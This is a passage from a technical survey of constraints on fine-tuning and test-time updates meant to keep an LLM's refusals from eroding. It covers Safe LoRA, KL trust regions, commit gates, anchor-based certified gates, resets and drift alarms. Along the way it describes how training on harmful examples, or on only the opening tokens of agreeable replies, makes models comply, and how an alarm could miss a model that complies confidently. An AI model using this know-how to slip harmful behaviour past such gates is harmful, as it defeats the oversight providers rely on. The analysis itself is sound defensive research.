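Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, give the most useful independent test of Safe LoRA. They trained four models on four harmless tasks and asked them 1,840 harmful questions. With the safest Safe LoRA setting, both Llama models gave fewer harmful answers than with ordinary LoRA on every task, but they were also less accurate. Results for the Qwen models varied by task and model. On school mathematics, the four-billion-parameter model became both safer and more accurate. On science questions, even the safest setting raised the eight-billion-parameter model's share of harmful answers from 5.7% to 6.6% and lowered its accuracy from 78% to 68%.

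Some of these safety scores are unreliable. Models trained on multiple-choice tasks often answered harmful questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge labeled many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

### How far

A *norm limit* caps the size of an update, for example by requiring ‖ΔW‖ ≤ c. Checking this limit takes little compute, but updates of equal size can have very different effects. In the two-weight model, adding (1, −1) or (−1, −1) moves the weights the same distance, 1.41, but the first leaves the refusal rate for the request (1, 1) at 88% and the second lowers it to 50%.

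Limiting the number of training steps isn't reliably safer either. When Antonelli and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on the harmful request itself, it fulfilled 18% of requests after one step and 6% after ten. When they supplied harmful examples to train on, a one-step limit would have helped with the two largest models. Qwen3 32B fulfilled none of the requests after one step and 78% after five, while Llama 3 70B rose from 10% to 94% over the same steps. However, the researchers hadn't tuned the training settings separately for these models, and Gemma 7B fulfilled 96% of requests after just one step.

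A provider can limit the change in behaviour instead. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the original model's probability of answer y, and q(y) is the updated model's. The divergence is 0 if both models give every answer the same probability. It is measured in *nats* with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms.

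One option is to add βD to the training loss, where D is the divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages divergence, but a strong enough training signal can outweigh it. A *trust region* instead sets a hard limit, D ≤ ε. Both methods need a set of prompts on which to measure D, and an average over many prompts can hide a large change on one of them.

Suppose the limit is 0.05 nats and the original model never gives a certain harmful answer. If the updated model gives it with probability α and reduces all other probabilities in proportion, the divergence is −log(1 − α). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

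α = 1 − e^(−0.05) = 4.9%

A user who samples ten answers then has a 39% chance of getting the harmful one at least once, since 1 − 0.951¹⁰ = 0.39. The limit allows larger shifts for answers that are already common. For example, an answer's probability could rise from 50% to 65%.

The order of p and q matters. D(p‖q) weights each answer by its original probability, so it gives little weight to answers that used to be rare, while D(q‖p) weights each answer by its new probability. If the harmful answer rises from one in a million to 4.9%, D(p‖q) is still about 0.05 nats, but D(q‖p) is 0.48. A provider that wants to prevent new harmful answers has a good reason to limit D(q‖p), or to limit both.

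### Gates that test an update before use

A *commit gate* tests a finished update before the service uses it. It works with any training procedure because it only compares the model before and after the update. If the change is too large, the gate can scale the update down or reject it.

Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, tested gates on a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. In their experiments, the model learned from eight passages in turn, with a new adapter for each. Before merging an adapter, the gate asked questions about the earlier passages. It used one of three measures:

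- the fall in the share of correct answers
- the fall in the model's confidence in its own answers, in bits per token
- the KL divergence D(q‖p), also in bits per token

If an adapter exceeded the limit, the program searched for the largest scale between 0.1 and 1 at which it passed, testing up to five values. If none passed, the gate rejected the adapter.

| What the gate limited | Limit | Average change in accuracy after eight updates | Total divergence from the original model |
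|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy | 7% | +5.0 points | 1.39 bits |
| Loss of accuracy | 10% | +4.1 points | 1.46 bits |
| Loss of confidence | 0.08 bits | +2.7 points | 1.35 bits |
| Loss of confidence | 0.06 bits | +1.8 points | 1.84 bits |
| KL divergence | 0.7 bits | +1.9 points | 1.56 bits |
| KL divergence | 0.5 bits | −2.5 points | 1.46 bits |

The accuracy gate did best, but each result comes from 12 runs, and accuracy on individual passages had standard errors of roughly 5 to 10 points. The differences between gates could therefore be due to chance. The comparison is with the model before any updates, so it doesn't show how much an ungated model would have forgotten. Hoy and Celik left extreme divergence values out of their statistics. These values usually came from single tokens to which the original model had assigned almost no probability, and a new harmful answer might also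 contain such tokens.

These gates protected factual knowledge, not refusals. A confidence gate would be a poor choice for refusals, because a model can start complying with harmful requests without becoming less confident in its answers. An accuracy gate could work if its questions included harmful requests and refusing them was scored as correct.

### A gate with a mathematical bound

Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, an October preprint, proposed a gate with a stricter rule, Certified Anchor-Based Adaptation. It sets aside some inputs, called *anchors*, which the update may not train on. The gate then tests fractions α of the way from the old weights θ to the proposed weights θ̂:

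θ(α) = (1 − α)θ + αθ̂

For each fraction, it computes D(p‖q) at every anchor and takes the maximum. It accepts the largest tested α for which this maximum is at most ε. Using the maximum instead of the average prevents many unchanged anchors from hiding one large change.

The test covers only the anchors. To extend it to other inputs, Ariq and Shahid prove that the divergence on any protected input is at most

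ε + Lρ

The proof assumes that every protected input lies within distance ρ of an anchor, measured in the model's internal representation, and that the divergence changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If ε = 0.05, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.25 nats, and an answer that started with zero probability could reach 22%.

Both assumptions are hard to justify for a language model. Halving ρ in a space with ten dimensions can take about 1,000 times as many anchors, and a language model's internal activity has thousands of dimensions. L can be very large if changing a few words turns an ordinary request into a harmful one. Ariq and Shahid didn't estimate ρ or L in their experiment. Their method targets accidental drift, and they don't claim that it stops an attacker.

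The test used only a single-layer model that recognised six physical activities from smartphone sensor data and learned from five groups of people in turn. With the gate set to ε = 0.05, the model's average accuracy across all groups was 88.5%, compared with 93.0% without the gate and 84.4% if it stopped learning after the first group. The gate reduced average forgetting from 1.0 percentage point to zero. These results show that the gate can run and that it restricts learning, but they provide little evidence about chat models.

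STABLE also doesn't check the first update, because there are no earlier passages to ask about, and Ariq and Shahid's gate accepts any update when it has no anchors. When each update lasts for only one answer, every update is a first update, so a provider would have to supply its own anchors, including harmful requests that the model should refuse.

### Small changes add up

Updates that each stay within a limit can together exceed it. The KL gate in STABLE allowed at most 0.7 bits of divergence per update, but the final model had diverged from the original by 1.56 bits.

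*Pinsker's inequality* gives a bound on the total change. It concerns *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of answers:

total variation ≤ √(D/2)

For 0.05 nats, the bound is √0.025 = 0.158, so one update can change the probability of any set of answers by at most 15.8 percentage points. These bounds add up to 0.95 after six updates and 1.11 after seven. Since total variation can never exceed 1, the sum no longer limits the change after seven updates.

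The sum is pessimistic, but a harmful answer could still become common quickly. The table shows the highest probability it could reach if each updated model may differ from the *previous* one by up to 0.05 nats.

| After update | Highest possible probability of an answer that began at 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 4 | 43% |

If the gate always compared the new model with the original, the limit would stay at 4.9%. Ariq and Shahid recommend tracking both comparisons. A service that stores the original weights can do this easily, but it will reject useful updates more often as a session goes on.

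The same problem occurs within a single answer, because a language model chooses one token at a time. If the limit of 0.05 nats applies to each token, the allowed divergence of the whole answer grows with its length. Pinsker's bound reaches 1 at 40 tokens, or about two sentences. A small change to the opening can also have a large effect. Antonelli and colleagues made models comply with harmful requests by training them only on the first 10 to 20 tokens of an agreeable reply. A gate for chat models would therefore need to compare complete answers, or use anchors that include partly written answers.

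### How long

The simplest way to limit how long an update lasts is a reset, which restores the original weights after each answer, at the end of a session, or after a fixed number of updates. If the update is stored in an adapter, the service only has to delete the adapter and any running averages the training algorithm has kept. If the update overwrote the original weights, the service has to reload a stored copy.

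Resets stop changes from accumulating and prevent one user's update from affecting the next user. They lose nothing useful when the questions are unrelated, as with the ARC puzzles, but they discard useful learning when experience carries over between tasks. For example, a reset after every task would have prevented Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent from building on its earlier weight updates.

The main objection to a reset is that the user already has the harmful answer by the time the service deletes the adapter. In Antonelli and colleagues' experiments, every harmful answer came before a reset. To keep a harmful answer from the user, a constraint has to act before the service releases it, as a projection or a gate does.

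Resetting the weights also leaves the conversation in place, so a harmful answer can still influence the next one through the context. If the next update trains on that conversation, some of the change that the reset removed may return.

### Alarms that decide when to reset

A service that keeps its updates could reset the model only when its performance declines. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm for models that adapt during use, intended to show when to take a model offline and retrain it. A service could also use the alarm to decide when to stop adapting the model or restore its original weights.

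The alarm estimates the average error of all predictions so far, including those from earlier versions of the model. During use, nobody supplies the correct answers, so the method relies on the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability of its most probable answer. Before deployment, the researchers use 1,000 labelled examples to find the level of uncertainty that best separates wrong predictions from right ones. They recalculate this threshold after each update, because an update can make the model more or less confident overall.

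The method then uses

average error ≥ share of uncertain predictions − share of original predictions that were uncertain but correct

where the last share comes from the labelled examples. Suppose 30% of the predictions in use are uncertain, and 8% of the original model's predictions on the labelled examples were uncertain but correct. The average error is then at least 22%. If the original error was 10% and the provider tolerates a rise of 5 points, the alarm should go off once there are enough predictions to rule out a chance fluctuation.

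Repeated checks would normally raise a false alarm eventually. The method limits this risk with a *confidence sequence*, a margin of error that holds at all times simultaneously, not just at one planned check. Schirmer and colleagues cap the chance of any false alarm during a run at 20%.

The tests covered four adaptation methods on image classifiers. When strong noise was added to the images, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every method. It did not go off on unaltered images, or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving the same answer for every image. For methods that adapt only the last layer, however, uncertainty was unreliable and the alarm failed under severe changes. Measuring how far each image was from the model's typical example of a class worked better.

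The guarantee assumes that, on new data, the share of cases that are uncertain but correct exceeds its original level by no more than the share that are confident but wrong. Checking this requires labels, which the service doesn't have. The assumption held in most of the image tests, but it may not hold for other models.

These results don't carry over directly to chat models. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, only one of which is correct, whereas a chat model can word a good answer in many ways. It may be uncertain about the wording of a harmless reply and certain about a harmful one. If an update made the model comply confidently, its uncertainty could fall and the alarm would not go off.

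A provider could replace uncertainty with an output classifier's score and track the share of harmful answers. But the alarm would still need many answers to distinguish a trend from chance. A session with eleven updates may be too short, and a single harmful answer would barely change the average.

### What constraints cost

The table shows how much of the accuracy gained by adapting a model remains under a constraint. The figures are calculated from Vishnubhotla and colleagues' results for Safe LoRA and from Ariq and Shahid's sensor experiment.

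| Constraint | Accuracy without adaptation | Unconstrained | Constrained | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, Llama 8B, school mathematics, most accurate setting | 45.9% | 68.5% | 67.8% | 97% |
| Safe LoRA, Llama 8B, school mathematics, safest setting | 45.9% | 68.5% | 49.7% | 17% |
| Safe LoRA, Llama 1B, science, most accurate setting | 26.1% | 55.4% | 47.4% | 73% |
| Anchor gate, sensor data, ε = 0.05 | 84.4% | 93.0% | 88.5% | 47% |
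| Anchor gate, sensor data, ε = 0.02 | 84.4% | 93.0% | 86.2% | 20% |

The two settings for school mathematics differ much more in accuracy than in safety. The model gave harmful answers to 3.2% of the questions with the more accurate setting and 2.5% with the safest, compared with 6.9% with ordinary LoRA. Someone could find such a setting by testing several. A service that trains an adapter for every question can't do this each time, so it would have to choose one setting in advance for all subjects.

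Gates also take time. If each test reads 100 anchors of 40 tokens, as in the earlier estimate for the perplexity check, it uses about as much compute as eight ordinary answers. Ariq and Shahid's gate tests 20 fractions of an update, which would use as much compute as 160 answers. STABLE tries only five, which would use as much as 40 answers. But STABLE's search relies on the divergence growing steadily with the size of the update. Ariq and Shahid prove this for a model with a single linear layer but not for LoRA.

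For a one-answer update, a service could test only the full update and use the original weights if it fails. The model would lose all the benefit of some updates that could have passed with a smaller step, but each test would take as much compute as eight answers instead of 40 or 160.
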